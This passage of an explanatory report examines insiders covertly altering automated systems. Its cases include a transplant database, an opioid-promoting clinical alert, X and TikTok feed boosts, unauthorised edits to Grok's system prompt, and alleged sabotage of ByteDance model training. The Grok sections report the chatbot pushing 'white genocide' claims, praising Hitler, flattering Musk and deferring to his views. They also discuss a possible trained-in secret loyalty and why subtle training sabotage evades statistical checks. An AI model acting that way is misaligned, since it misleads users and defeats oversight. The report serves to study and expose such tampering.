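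Bynon told the inspectors that he did this "to ensure patients were safely transplanted" and that no other doctor at the hospital took part. A lawyer for some of the patients' families told Miller he found it "mind-boggling" that nobody there had noticed. The hospital has since restricted access to the database, required more documentation, assigned a second person to validate entries, and added audits by a quality manager. A follow-up inspection found the hospital fully compliant. But in February 2025 the network declared it a "member not in good standing", its most severe sanction.

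### The case against the surgeon

A grand jury indicted Bynon on January 14, 2026, on five counts of making false statements in health care matters. Prosecutors say he made five patients ineligible for liver offers between March 2023 and March 2024. According to *Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients’ medical records*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, the patients, their families and other members of their care teams did not know, and Medicare kept paying for care as if the patients could still receive a liver.

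The Independent's *Houston doctor indicted on charges he falsified records* describes what happened to each patient. One was ineligible for about 149 days and died in February 2024. Another was ineligible for about 69 days and died in December 2023 during surgery to receive a new liver. A third, who needed a transplant urgently, died two days after the alleged change. The remaining two received transplants at other hospitals. The indictment gives no motive.

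These dates do not show that the changes caused any of the deaths. Whether they did depends on which livers became available while each patient was ineligible and whether the patient could have survived the operation. Investigators could check the first factor by applying the original criteria to the donors from those weeks and counting the offers that the altered criteria blocked.

KPRC's *Memorial Hermann physician accused of falsifying records to deny patients life-saving care* (2026) reported that Bynon pleaded not guilty. His lawyer, Samy Khalil, said everything Bynon did was "lawful and in good faith" and called the prosecution misguided. ABC13's *Former surgeon accused of altering patient records* (2026) describes a motion to dismiss the case in which Bynon acknowledged changing the criteria of all five patients. He argued that they were too ill for a transplant, that he kept them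 on the active list until they improved, and that this was consistent with UNOS guidance from the COVID-19 pandemic.

According to an unsigned account on Puresource News, prosecutors replied that a jury should weigh those arguments, and the judge ended the hearing without a ruling. The court had first scheduled the trial for April 6. The case was still open in August, when Parker, Saavedra and Martinez (2026) reported in *Former Memorial Hermann transplant physician accused of falsifying patient records* that Bynon was due back in court on the 20th.

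Bynon admits making the changes, so the dispute is now about whether he was entitled to make them. Setting donor criteria is an ordinary part of a transplant surgeon's job, so the changes may not have been unauthorised in the way the red codes in Zhengzhou were. But a hospital can also mark a patient as temporarily inactive, which shows colleagues that the patient isn't receiving offers. Bynon says he made a judgement about the patients' health, yet he recorded it in fields about donors, where few people would look for it. Patients and the doctors treating them surely had a right to know that no offers could come. If he kept this from them, as prosecutors allege, he was tampering with the system even if he meant well.

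### Implausible records and suspicious patterns

The hospital didn't explain in its statement what first drew the network's attention. One record could have been enough, because a requirement for a 300-pound toddler is plainly absurd. Software can look for such entries with plausibility checks, which test whether a value makes sense.

The simplest check sets limits on each field separately, and it would have missed most of these changes because a donor can be eight years old and a donor can weigh 150 pounds. A better check compares fields with each other, so it catches a very low maximum age combined with a high minimum weight. It can also compare the criteria with the patient and flag for review an adult who can accept livers only from young children.

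A more general check would measure the combined effect of a patient's donor criteria. The network could take every donor from the past year, count how many would have passed each active patient's filter, and flag any patient whose count is close to zero. This would work whichever field someone had altered. It would also flag some small children whose criteria are narrow for good reason, so someone other than the surgeon who set the criteria should review the alerts. An insider who knew the cut-off could still keep a patient's count just above it. The check would also miss a minimum donor weight of 150 pounds with no age restriction, which would reduce a patient's chances but leave plenty of adult donors.

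None of these checks would have helped in Sofia, where all 24 assignments named an eligible juror. The evidence appeared only when somebody sorted the cases by judge and counted them. A routine count could have exposed the problem much sooner. With 250 jurors, two independent draws per case and 27 cases, the chance that any juror is drawn five or more times is less than one in a thousand. The court had the records to do this count, but a news site published it.

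Tampering would be harder to detect in the Corporate Commercial Bank case than in either of the others. A rigged draw can pick a judge whom an honest draw could also have picked, and a single case forms no pattern. Neither kind of check would catch an insider who interferes only once, in the case that matters to him. Investigators have to rely on the record of the draw, and the council never received the record of the initial selection.

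## How have firms secretly changed what their software recommends?

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, changed the advice that its software gave to tens of thousands of doctors. It did so under a contract with Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, which wanted doctors to prescribe more of its opioids.

Practice Fusion let doctors use its electronic medical records for free and earned its money from advertisers and drug companies. Some of that money paid for clinical decision support alerts, which appear while a doctor has a patient's record open. Each alert follows a simple rule, with no machine learning. For instance, if the record shows that a patient is due for a vaccine, the software suggests giving it. Brouwer (2020), writing for the Vermont newspaper Seven Days, reported that the drug company Merck sponsored an alert of that kind. According to the newspaper, sponsored alerts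 were legal as long as they followed established medical guidelines.

### An alert designed to sell opioids

The fullest account of the deal is the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion agreed was true. Practice Fusion and Purdue began talks in 2013. They first discussed an alert that would screen patients for a history of substance abuse, but dropped the idea. By March 2015, a Practice Fusion sales representative was telling colleagues that the average dose of Purdue's leading opioid was falling because doctors had become wary of high doses.

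Practice Fusion proposed an alert aimed at patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids. The second group mattered because immediate-release opioids were less dangerous than Purdue's extended-release ones but earned Purdue less. A Practice Fusion manager estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in revenue. He told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person.

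The contract took effect on March 1, 2016. Purdue agreed to pay $815,100 for work on the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past records, or $959,700 in total. The contract stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of Purdue's products, although both companies expected the project to increase sales. These terms would have reassured an auditor who read only the contract.

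Purdue's marketing staff helped to write the alert. In January 2016 its director of e-marketing asked for a box that doctors could tick to record that they had started a patient on an extended-release opioid. The director thought the box would prompt doctors to reconsider the patient's treatment. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience of treating pain or prescribing these drugs, approved adding them to the alert's treatment options. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (2020) alleges that drug companies also set the criteria for when sponsored alerts appeared. That allegation covers Practice Fusion's deals in general, and the company's admissions give more detail about Purdue's edits to the treatment options than about who chose the criteria.

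The finished product had three alerts. The first prompted the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from zero to ten. The second suggested a longer questionnaire for patients who had scored four or more at least twice in three months, or who had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third called for a follow-up plan and offered a menu of nine options in alphabetical order, including physical therapy, surgery and referral to a specialist. One was opioid therapy, with extended-release opioids named in parentheses.

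Someone who rated their pain a four with a sprained ankle in May and again with a toothache in July could therefore trigger a menu that included extended-release opioids. The drug's official label reserved it for pain severe enough to need round-the-clock, long-term treatment when the alternatives were inadequate. Two weeks after the contract began, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a guideline advising doctors who were starting a patient on opioids for chronic pain to use immediate-release ones. The people building the alert at both companies read the guideline but left its recommendations out of the alert.

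### What a doctor could see

The alert ran from July 2016 until spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. In its first five months, it came up during 21 million visits by 7.5 million patients.

A doctor who knew the CDC guideline could have noticed that the menu presented extended-release opioids as equal to safer treatments. But the screen didn't show that a drug maker's marketing department had edited the menu, or that the sellers had forecast how many new opioid patients it would produce. The alert named no brand. The two companies presented it to doctors as objective medical guidance, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty To Obstructing Government Investigations*.

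Practice Fusion may have disclosed that Purdue funded the pain alert. The medical blog Docnotes (2020) found that the company's information on another alert, for a rare condition called Gaucher disease, listed the drug company Genzyme as the funder. Docnotes did not establish whether the pain alert had a similar disclosure. Naming Purdue as the funder would still not have told doctors about the edits or the sales forecast. Jamie Weisman, a dermatologist who had used the software for five years, said in the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020) that she had learned of the partnership only that week.

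The number of prescriptions the alert caused is less certain. Practice Fusion admitted that doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who didn't. But doctors who treat a lot of pain would receive more of these alerts and prescribe more opioids anyway. In December 2016 the company told Purdue that prescriptions had shifted from immediate-release to extended-release drugs since the alert's launch. That is somewhat better evidence, although other things may have changed over the same months. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) contains a sentence attributing tens of thousands of extra prescriptions to the alert, but Practice Fusion had to admit this only if the company broke the agreement and failed to fix the breach.

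A Purdue lawyer attended the December presentation, objected that the programme had not had a proper legal review, and considered pausing it. The material Practice Fusion then sent for the review left out the commercial purpose, and the alert kept running for more than two years.

### How the deal came out

Investigators came to Practice Fusion through a lawsuit over an unrelated death. Annette Monachelli, a Vermont innkeeper, died of a brain haemorrhage in 2013, and her husband sued her doctor. The doctor had ordered a brain scan through the clinic's records software, but it was never done. Owen Foster, the government lawyer who defended the clinic, began collecting complaints about the software's maker, eClinicalWorks. As Seven Days recounts, that work led to a $155 million settlement in 2017 and then to inquiries into other vendors, including Practice Fusion.

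In March 2017 Foster's office requested documents from Practice Fusion in a civil investigation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Allscripts' Practice Fusion hit with grand jury subpoena over meaningful use claims*. The company repeatedly told the government that it had found nothing troubling, and tried to limit what it handed over. In November 2018 prosecutors told the company that they did not consider it cooperative, and then ran part of the investigation covertly. The company started to cooperate only when prosecutors said in spring 2019 that they were ready to bring charges. It also removed every alert that a drug company had paid for.

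The case relied on emails, presentations and contracts, and some of that evidence nearly disappeared. Steven Mack, who had been Practice Fusion's main contact with Purdue, deleted hundreds of relevant files from his work laptop. He pleaded guilty to attempted obstruction, and in 2024 a judge gave him a year's probation and a $20,000 fine (HHS-OIG, *Pennsylvania Man Sentenced To Probation And $20,000 Fine*, 2024).

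In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. This consisted of a $25.4 million criminal fine, the $959,700 it had received from Purdue, and $118.6 million to settle civil claims. Some of those claims concerned 13 other sponsored alerts and false statements about the software's features. The company admitted only to the opioid deal. It had to publish the underlying documents and get an outside body's approval before it released any new sponsored alert. Its new owner, Allscripts, said the conduct predated its purchase of the company and that it had since strengthened compliance.

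Prosecutors at first called the drug maker "Pharma Co. X". Brouwer identified it as Purdue by matching the court filings to other documents about the programme. Purdue pleaded guilty that November. Donoghue reports in *Vermont plays big part in $5 billion fine for Purdue Pharma* that a court ordered Purdue in April 2026 to pay more than $5 billion in criminal penalties for this and other offences.

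Practice Fusion approved the alert internally. Managers negotiated it, the chief medical officer accepted its menu, and the company released it as a normal feature. A check that the running software matched the approved version would have found nothing wrong. An independent clinician could have caught the bad advice by comparing the menu with the CDC guideline, but would have needed the emails to learn why the advice was there.

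### A thousandfold boost for one user

Twitter allegedly boosted the posts of its owner, Elon Musk, who bought the social network in October 2022 and later renamed it X. During the Super Bowl in February 2023, a post of his drew less attention than one by President Biden. At 2:36 the next morning, his cousin James Musk sent Twitter's engineers an urgent request for help with "an issue with engagement across the platform", according to *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* in the technology newsletter Platformer. Platformer reported that by that afternoon Twitter was multiplying the score of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000.

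Twitter's "For You" feed collects posts that a user might like, scores each one and puts the highest scores first. If the best rival post scores 0.8 and Musk's scores 0.002, multiplying his score by 1,000 raises it to 2 and puts his post first. Almost any post of his would then beat almost anything else, though he would not get 1,000 times as many views, because each user's feed has only one top position. According to Futurism's summary of the report, engineers called the setting a "power user multiplier".

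Platformer based its account on internal documents and interviews with people familiar with the events. If accurate, these sources establish who ordered the change and roughly what it did, which nobody could learn by looking at a feed. But readers can't check anonymous sources, and Platformer did not publish the code. Users complained at the time that their feeds were full of Musk's posts, which supports the claim that something had changed, though a bug could have had the same effect.

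Twitter also had an innocent reason to intervene. By some internal estimates, it was showing Musk's posts only about half as often as it should have, though some engineers thought his reach had dropped because so many people had blocked or muted him. A fault that halved his exposure would justify a repair, but hardly boosting his posts by a factor of 1,000.

Fortune (2023) reported that Musk called the article "bogus" and blamed a "disgruntled employee". He added that his views and likes over the previous six months, especially relative to his number of followers, disproved the claim, and he mentioned a brief bug. Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy* reports his denial and Platformer's further claim that a smaller boost remained.

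Six-month figures are a weak test of a boost that lasted a few days. If the boost doubled his views for two days out of 180, his total would rise by about 1%. Daily figures would have been much more useful, especially if he had also released the multiplier's change history.

### A jump in July 2024

In *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X during the 2024 US election* (2024), Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic used only public engagement counts to look for a later boost to Musk's posts. They compared his account with those of other prominent users and found a structural break, an abrupt shift in the usual level of engagement, around July 13, 2024. After that date, Musk's posts received 138% more views and 238% more retweets than before, and his gains exceeded those of the comparison accounts.

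Musk endorsed Donald Trump for president that day, about half an hour after a gunman tried to kill Trump at a rally. Both events would have brought Musk more readers without any change to the software. The comparison group controls for increases that all prominent accounts shared, such as those from heavier use of X during an election, but not for a surge of interest in Musk himself.

The sizes of the two increases are also consistent with that explanation. Views rose to 2.38 times their old level and retweets to 3.38 times, so retweets per view rose by about 42%. If X had merely shown his posts to people who cared less about them, retweets per view should have fallen. More enthusiastic readers probably account for some of the jump, although a boost could have added to it.

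Enthusiasm is a weaker explanation for what Graham and Andrejevic found when they compared political accounts. After the break, Republican-leaning accounts gained more views than Democratic-leaning ones, but showed no such advantage in retweets or likes. This could have happened because the feed showed Republican posts to more people, or because more people were reading political news without reacting to it. Graham and Andrejevic had a small sample, partly because X had cut off most academic access to its data, and they presented their result as a sign of possible bias. Such data can show when something changed and who gained, but not whether anyone edited the ranking.

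### The label in the published code

On March 31, 2023, six weeks after Platformer's report, Twitter published much of its recommendation code. Readers soon found a label called "author_is_elon", next to others for "power users", Democrats and Republicans. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to measure whether a change to the system helped or hurt particular groups. Musk said he had not known about the labels and that they should not be there, and the company deleted them from the published code.

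The label proves that Twitter's software singled Musk out, but not that it boosted his posts. The published code used the label to measure how his posts performed and attached no multiplier to it. The company's explanation is plausible, since engineers often track how an update affects different groups.

Measuring how many views one person's posts get can still lead to a system that favours him. Suppose engineers test ten updates, each of which slightly raises or lowers the views on Musk's posts, and managers reject any update that lowers them. After a year the system would favour him without any line of code that multiplies his score. Someone reading the code would find only the label used for measurement. To find the bias, an auditor would need the record of which updates the company rejected and why.

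Outsiders also could not confirm that Twitter's servers were running the published code. A company can publish a clean version and run a different one, or publish an accurate version and change the code on its servers the next day. Even an accurate copy from March would not show what the servers had been doing in February unless the company also released its edit history.

Twitter also held back the ranking model's weights and its training data. Those omissions matter because the code describes how to compute a score, while the weights largely determine which posts score well. An auditor reading the benefit office's rules file from earlier could see that a late report is worth 20 points. Twitter's release was closer to a rules file with the instruction "add the points for a late report" but no number.

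Publishing the code still helped, because it exposed the label within hours and gave outsiders a description to compare with X's later behaviour. It also makes some lies riskier, since an employee who knows that the running system differs from the published code can point to the exact lines.

### The Paris investigation

French prosecutors are now testing whether a law against computer tampering applies to a platform's own managers. In January 2025 the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office received two reports about the alleged use of X's algorithm for foreign interference, one from a member of parliament and the other from a senior official at a public institution (Vidalon, 2025).

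On July 9 the office asked the gendarmerie, one of France's national police forces, to investigate the company and individuals connected to it. heise online's *Manipulation* lists the two suspected offences: tampering with the operation of an automated data processing system as an organised gang, and fraudulently extracting data from such a system. X called the investigation politically motivated. FBC News' *Paris prosecutors* (2025) reported the prosecutors' reply that they had asked for information about the algorithm, not private data, and that X had not officially responded.

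The case then grew well beyond ranking. When investigators searched X's Paris offices in February 2026, they were also looking into alleged complicity in possessing and spreading child sexual abuse images, sexual deepfakes and denial of crimes against humanity, according to JURIST's *France prosecutors search platform X offices for alleged cybercrimes* (2026). Some of these suspicions concerned the output of Grok, X's built-in chatbot, so the search does not show that prosecutors had found evidence of a rigged feed.

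Prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, for voluntary interviews on April 20, and Musk did not attend. On May 7 they opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, including X Corp and xAI, under formal investigation. Under French law, that step does not decide guilt, but it requires serious or consistent evidence that a person may have taken part in an offence.

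In late August, Johanna Brousse, the head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling, in a book due out on September 2, for Musk to be placed under formal investigation (Noude, 2026, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*). Her demand suggests that the judges had not yet done so.

The tampering offence comes from Article 323-2 of the French Penal Code, which punishes anyone who obstructs or distorts the operation of an automated data processing system. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten for an organised gang. Prosecutors have to prove that somebody deliberately made the system work in a way it should not have. They don't have to prove fraudulent access, which a separate article covers, so an employee with a valid password can commit the offence.

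An owner is a harder case because the owner normally decides how the system should work. If Musk tells his engineers to rank his posts first, his lawyers can argue that this is now how the system is supposed to work. By that argument, no change the owner approves could count as distorting the platform.

On January 7, 2020, the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, held that the Penal Code's computer offences do not apply to a person who has the right to change data and deletes some without hiding this from the system's other users. The ruling seems to leave room for prosecuting authorised people who hide their changes. However, it concerned deleted data, not a ranking formula, and a court might not count the millions of people who read X as "other users".

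The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommendation systems in their terms and conditions. If X secretly ranked posts by something else, prosecutors could also call the difference a distortion. To prove it, they would need the code, settings and change records from that period, most of which X holds.

### TikTok's heating button

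TikTok's staff could boost videos with an ordinary tool, a practice the company called "heating". Emily Baker-White of Forbes revealed it in *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (2023), using internal documents and interviews with current and former employees. Staff picked a video and set the number of views it should get, and the software placed it in people's feeds until it reached that number. TikTok did not label these videos, so viewers would assume the algorithm had chosen them.

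According to an internal TikTok document, "heated" videos, which the company had chosen to promote, accounted for about 1–2% of all daily views. TikTok said it promoted some videos to diversify what people saw and to introduce celebrities and new creators. It also said that only a few people in the United States could approve promotions there, and that promoted videos made up about 0.002% of videos in For You feeds.

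The two figures can both be right, since one is based on views and the other appears to be based on videos. If they covered the same feeds at the same time, a heated video would get 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average one. They probably did not, because the company's figure was for the United States and the document may have been older.

TikTok's managers had approved the heating tool, and using it to attract a celebrity was company policy, even if viewers never learned of it. Baker-White reports that some employees also broke company rules by heating their own accounts and those of people close to them, and that one account gained more than three million views this way. Neither a viewer nor an auditor who saw only the feed could have told those videos from the ones TikTok meant to promote. The tool's records would show the difference if they listed who had heated each video and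 who had approved it.

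## Who has altered chatbots and models in training?

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A user who asked why enterprise software is hard to replace might get an answer about attacks on white farmers and the song "Kill the Boer", according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Journalists, courts and human rights groups have widely disputed the claim that these farmers face a genocide.

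xAI explained itself the following evening. It said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that xAI reversed the change.

xAI did not publish the text of the edit, name the person who made it or explain how it got past the reviewers. It also did not say what happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out. Grok offered some wording of its own, telling users that its prompt had asked it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real. But language models often make such things up, as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white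 genocide into conversations* warns.

If xAI's account is right, this was tampering under every definition discussed earlier, but there is little other evidence of what happened. Musk had amplified similar claims about South Africa himself, and a Rolling Stone writer asked Grok whether Musk was the rogue employee. Grok's reply expressed doubt, but it has no value as evidence. Nothing xAI released identifies the person responsible, whereas the disciplinary commission in Zhengzhou named the officials it blamed.

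xAI had blamed an employee once before. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, confirmed it, according to techyes' *Grok blocked results saying Musk and Trump ‘spread misinformation’*. In a post he later deleted, which Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, quotes, Babuschkin said that an employee had thought the change would help and made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI said the employee had previously worked at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*. That does not explain why one person could change the prompt alone. By May xAI said it had a review process, so either it had added one since February or employees could get around the one it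 had.

Users found the February instruction by reading Grok's system prompt. Babuschkin said xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that people could see what it was asking Grok to do. If xAI had hidden the prompt, users would have had to notice that certain sources were missing from answers about two people. The May edit was much easier to spot, probably because a system prompt is included with every message, so a clumsy instruction in it can show up in any conversation.

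### xAI's three promises

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, and a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that automated systems missed.

All three promises had their first serious test within two months. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the July 4 weekend xAI edited the published prompt to tell Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. On July 8 Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took it offline and apologised later that week. In a statement quoted in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update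 to code "upstream" of the bot, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, that accidentally restored old instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, these instructions made Grok susceptible to the views in users' posts, including extremist ones.

xAI described the incident as an accident, and there is no public evidence of anything worse. But outsiders could learn little about it from the published prompts. On July 10 Willison guessed that the "politically incorrect" line was the root of the problem, in a note collected in his *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*. Two days later he added that xAI had blamed different text, including a line telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people. That line appeared nowhere in the history of the prompts xAI had published on GitHub. If xAI's explanation is correct, Willison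 had picked out the wrong instruction despite reading the published prompts carefully. He also reports an objection from Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt change alone could make other companies' models behave this way. If Bicking is right, Grok's training was partly to blame too.

Whether xAI has kept its promise to block unreviewed changes is harder to judge, because outsiders cannot see its reviews. The July update altered code that fed instructions to Grok, so a rule that covered only the prompt file would not have stopped it. In its December 2025 risk framework, xAI (2025) lists system prompts among its safeguards and describes access controls to stop outsiders from stealing the weights, but it does not say who must approve a prompt change. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the framework "lacks a defined decision-making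 authority" and has no audit or oversight body. xAI may still review every prompt edit internally, but it has given outsiders little reason to rely on that.

Monitoring worked poorly in July, when Grok's offensive posts continued for 16 hours, according to *Grok's Meltdown* (Ticong, 2025). In May, before xAI had promised a monitoring team, Grok seemed normal again by the next day. The December framework still cites having staff watch Grok's public replies on X as a way to respond rapidly.

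xAI's publication of its prompts improved for a while. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) credited xAI with regularly releasing the full prompts for its Grok products, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta released none for their frontier systems. But according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI apparently added instructions against misuse in late August and published them only later.

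Gizmodo (2026) reported that SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and that the company became SpaceXAI in July. The collection of Grok prompts on SpaceXAI's GitHub page was last updated on November 18, 2025, although other projects on the page have updates from September 2026. The company could have kept its promise to publish the prompts only if it had changed none of them for about ten months, which seems very unlikely. In 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products, but the Future of Life Institute noted that July that xAI had released "some".

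As a result, explanations for Grok's later embarrassments are harder to check. In November 2025 its answers described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Einstein. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that Musk blamed users who phrase questions to provoke a bad answer. In August 2026 Grok's answers contained false accusations against Musk and calls for assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that the explanation given was prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in text the model reads. Both explanations are plausible, and neither involves an insider. Confirming them would require the prompts and logs from those days, and the French judges investigating X are better placed than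 the public to demand them.

### What a published prompt proves

A prompt on GitHub shows what the company says it tells its model, and when it changed the wording. As with Twitter's published ranking code, outsiders cannot see whether the servers use the published version. In July 2025 xAI was still copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, so the page could be out of date even if everyone was honest. Willison suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Automatic updates would fix the delays, but they would have revealed the July instructions only if xAI also published text that reached Grok from other parts of the software.

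Other companies' models also receive text that customers don't see. In August 2025, Willison sent GPT-5 a request through OpenAI's interface for programmers, and it gave the day's date although he had not supplied it. When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it still gave the date, in French. OpenAI was evidently adding its own instructions, and anyone who read only the developer's prompt would have missed them.

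Users can also ask a chatbot to recite its prompt and compare the answer with the published version. This sometimes works, but Willison ran into difficulties with Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of Grok. An anonymous user reported that it refused to reveal its prompt and said it had instructions not to. Willison first took this as a retreat from xAI's openness. He then learned that the website might be failing to display parts of the prompt because of their formatting. When another user extracted some text, Willison realised that Grok might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search and recited that, and he concluded that it was impossible to tell.

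The last possibility complicates any check of this kind, because a chatbot that can search the web could recite the published prompt perfectly while running on a different one.

### Why did Grok look up Musk's views?

Grok 4 came out on July 9, 2025, and users soon noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* reported that this surprised some experts. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behavior on his first attempt. He asked whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Its displayed reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it then answered "Israel".

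According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, others saw Grok 4 search for Musk's views when it was asked about abortion, the First Amendment and US immigration policy, but not when it was asked about the best type of mango.

When Willison asked Grok for its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, neither mentioned Musk, although a hidden instruction to consult him would explain all this. The prompt instructed Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. Willison's best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so searched for Musk's views when asked for its own.

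Grok's response changed with the wording of the question, which fits this guess. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides, even though the prompt demanded a single word. Another user who asked the original question saw Grok search for its own past statements instead and then answer "Palestine". On July 15 xAI gave much the same explanation as Willison and added an instruction for Grok to rely on independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

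A model can turn to Musk's posts without anyone having tampered with it or intended that result. It can learn from ordinary text who owns its developer, and learn separately to search when it lacks an answer. The combination can lead it to search for what Musk has posted.

Deliberate training could produce the same searches. If someone had trained Grok to adopt Musk's position whenever a user asked for its opinion, it would also have searched for his views when asked about "you" and ignored them when asked about "one". The innocent explanation still seems more likely, because Grok displayed the searches to anyone who opened the log and its behaviour varied between attempts. Someone building a secret loyalty would probably have tried to hide the searches and make the behaviour consistent. Ruling out a deliberate cause would require the training data and the records of who chose it, which xAI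 has. In either case, a user who wanted a second opinion and got Musk's would be misled.

### Alleged sabotage at ByteDance

ByteDance, TikTok's owner, accused an intern, the doctoral student Tian Keyu, of tampering with code in June and July 2024 to disrupt a model training project. The company says he did it because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated. It dismissed him that August, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024).

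The incident became public in October, when rumours about the intern and ByteDance's AI training spread on Chinese social media, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*. ByteDance described a smaller incident, eWEEK reported, saying that the interference affected one research project but no official projects or other business. It also said the intern had worked in its advertising technology team and had no experience in its AI Lab.

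In November ByteDance sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The Haidian District People's Court in Beijing accepted the case, according to Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) reports that suing an intern for so much is unusual in China and that ByteDance declined to comment.

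eWEEK suggested that the suit meant the damage might be worse than ByteDance had first indicated. That is possible, but the sum is what ByteDance asked for, and a company that wants to deter other employees has reason to ask for a lot. A court's acceptance of a claim also says nothing about whether the claim is true. It is unclear whether the court has ruled since, so the accusation remains ByteDance's side of the story.

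Days after news of the suit, an image-generation paper that Tian had co-authored won an award from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Xu (2024), in *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance*, reports that ByteDance's own commercial technology department had published the paper with Peking University. The award shows that someone in a junior role can have a great deal of expertise, though it has no bearing on whether Tian did what ByteDance alleges. A company that sets access by seniority may underestimate what an intern could do.

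If ByteDance's dates are right, the interference went on for weeks, whereas users noticed the May change to Grok within hours. Anyone who asks about software and gets even one reply about South Africa can tell that something has gone wrong. Disappointing training runs, however, are routine, because bad data, faulty hardware, poor settings and accidental bugs can all cause them.

Suppose a team's model scores an average of 70 on a test, with a standard deviation of 1 point from random variation between training runs (these numbers are invented). An insider makes a change that lowers the average by 1 point. A score of 69 would not prove tampering, since about one run in six would score that low or lower without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test, the team would need about 16 runs with the change and 16 without it. Few teams could afford to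 train a large model 32 times to check a suspicion.

Comparing the training code with a saved copy would take far less work, provided the insider could not alter both, but somebody first has to suspect the code. Anyone on X could raise the alarm about Grok. But only the team training a research model is likely to notice it falling slightly short, and according to ByteDance, the person responsible worked on that team.

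## Does requiring a second person's approval work?

xAI said the employee who edited Grok's prompt in February 2025 did it without asking anyone. Organisations usually guard against this with separation of duties, the rule that no one person can make, approve and release the same change. The idea comes from accounting. A clerk who could enter an invoice, approve it and sign the cheque could pay a company that doesn't exist, so firms give those tasks to different people. The clerk can then steal this way only if a colleague helps or fails to check the invoice.

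Software teams apply the rule mainly through code review. A programmer submits a change, and a colleague compares it with the old version and approves or rejects it. Texas A&M University, for example, requires someone other than the developer to review and approve any change to code.

An organisation can require further permission before a change goes into the running system. NIST's catalogue of security controls, which STIG Viewer reproduces, includes "dual authorization", which requires two people qualified to judge a change to act together before a protected component can be changed. The organisation chooses which components to protect, so it can protect its code and leave its settings open.

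The second person need not be a programmer. A paper on change management from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, gives the main responsibility for authorising a change to the program's users, who then check with the developers that it is feasible. Under this rule, a programmer in the imaginary benefit office could not lower the threshold unless the head of investigations asked for it. The claimants would have no say, because they again do not count as users.

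### A parameter that makes one model copy others

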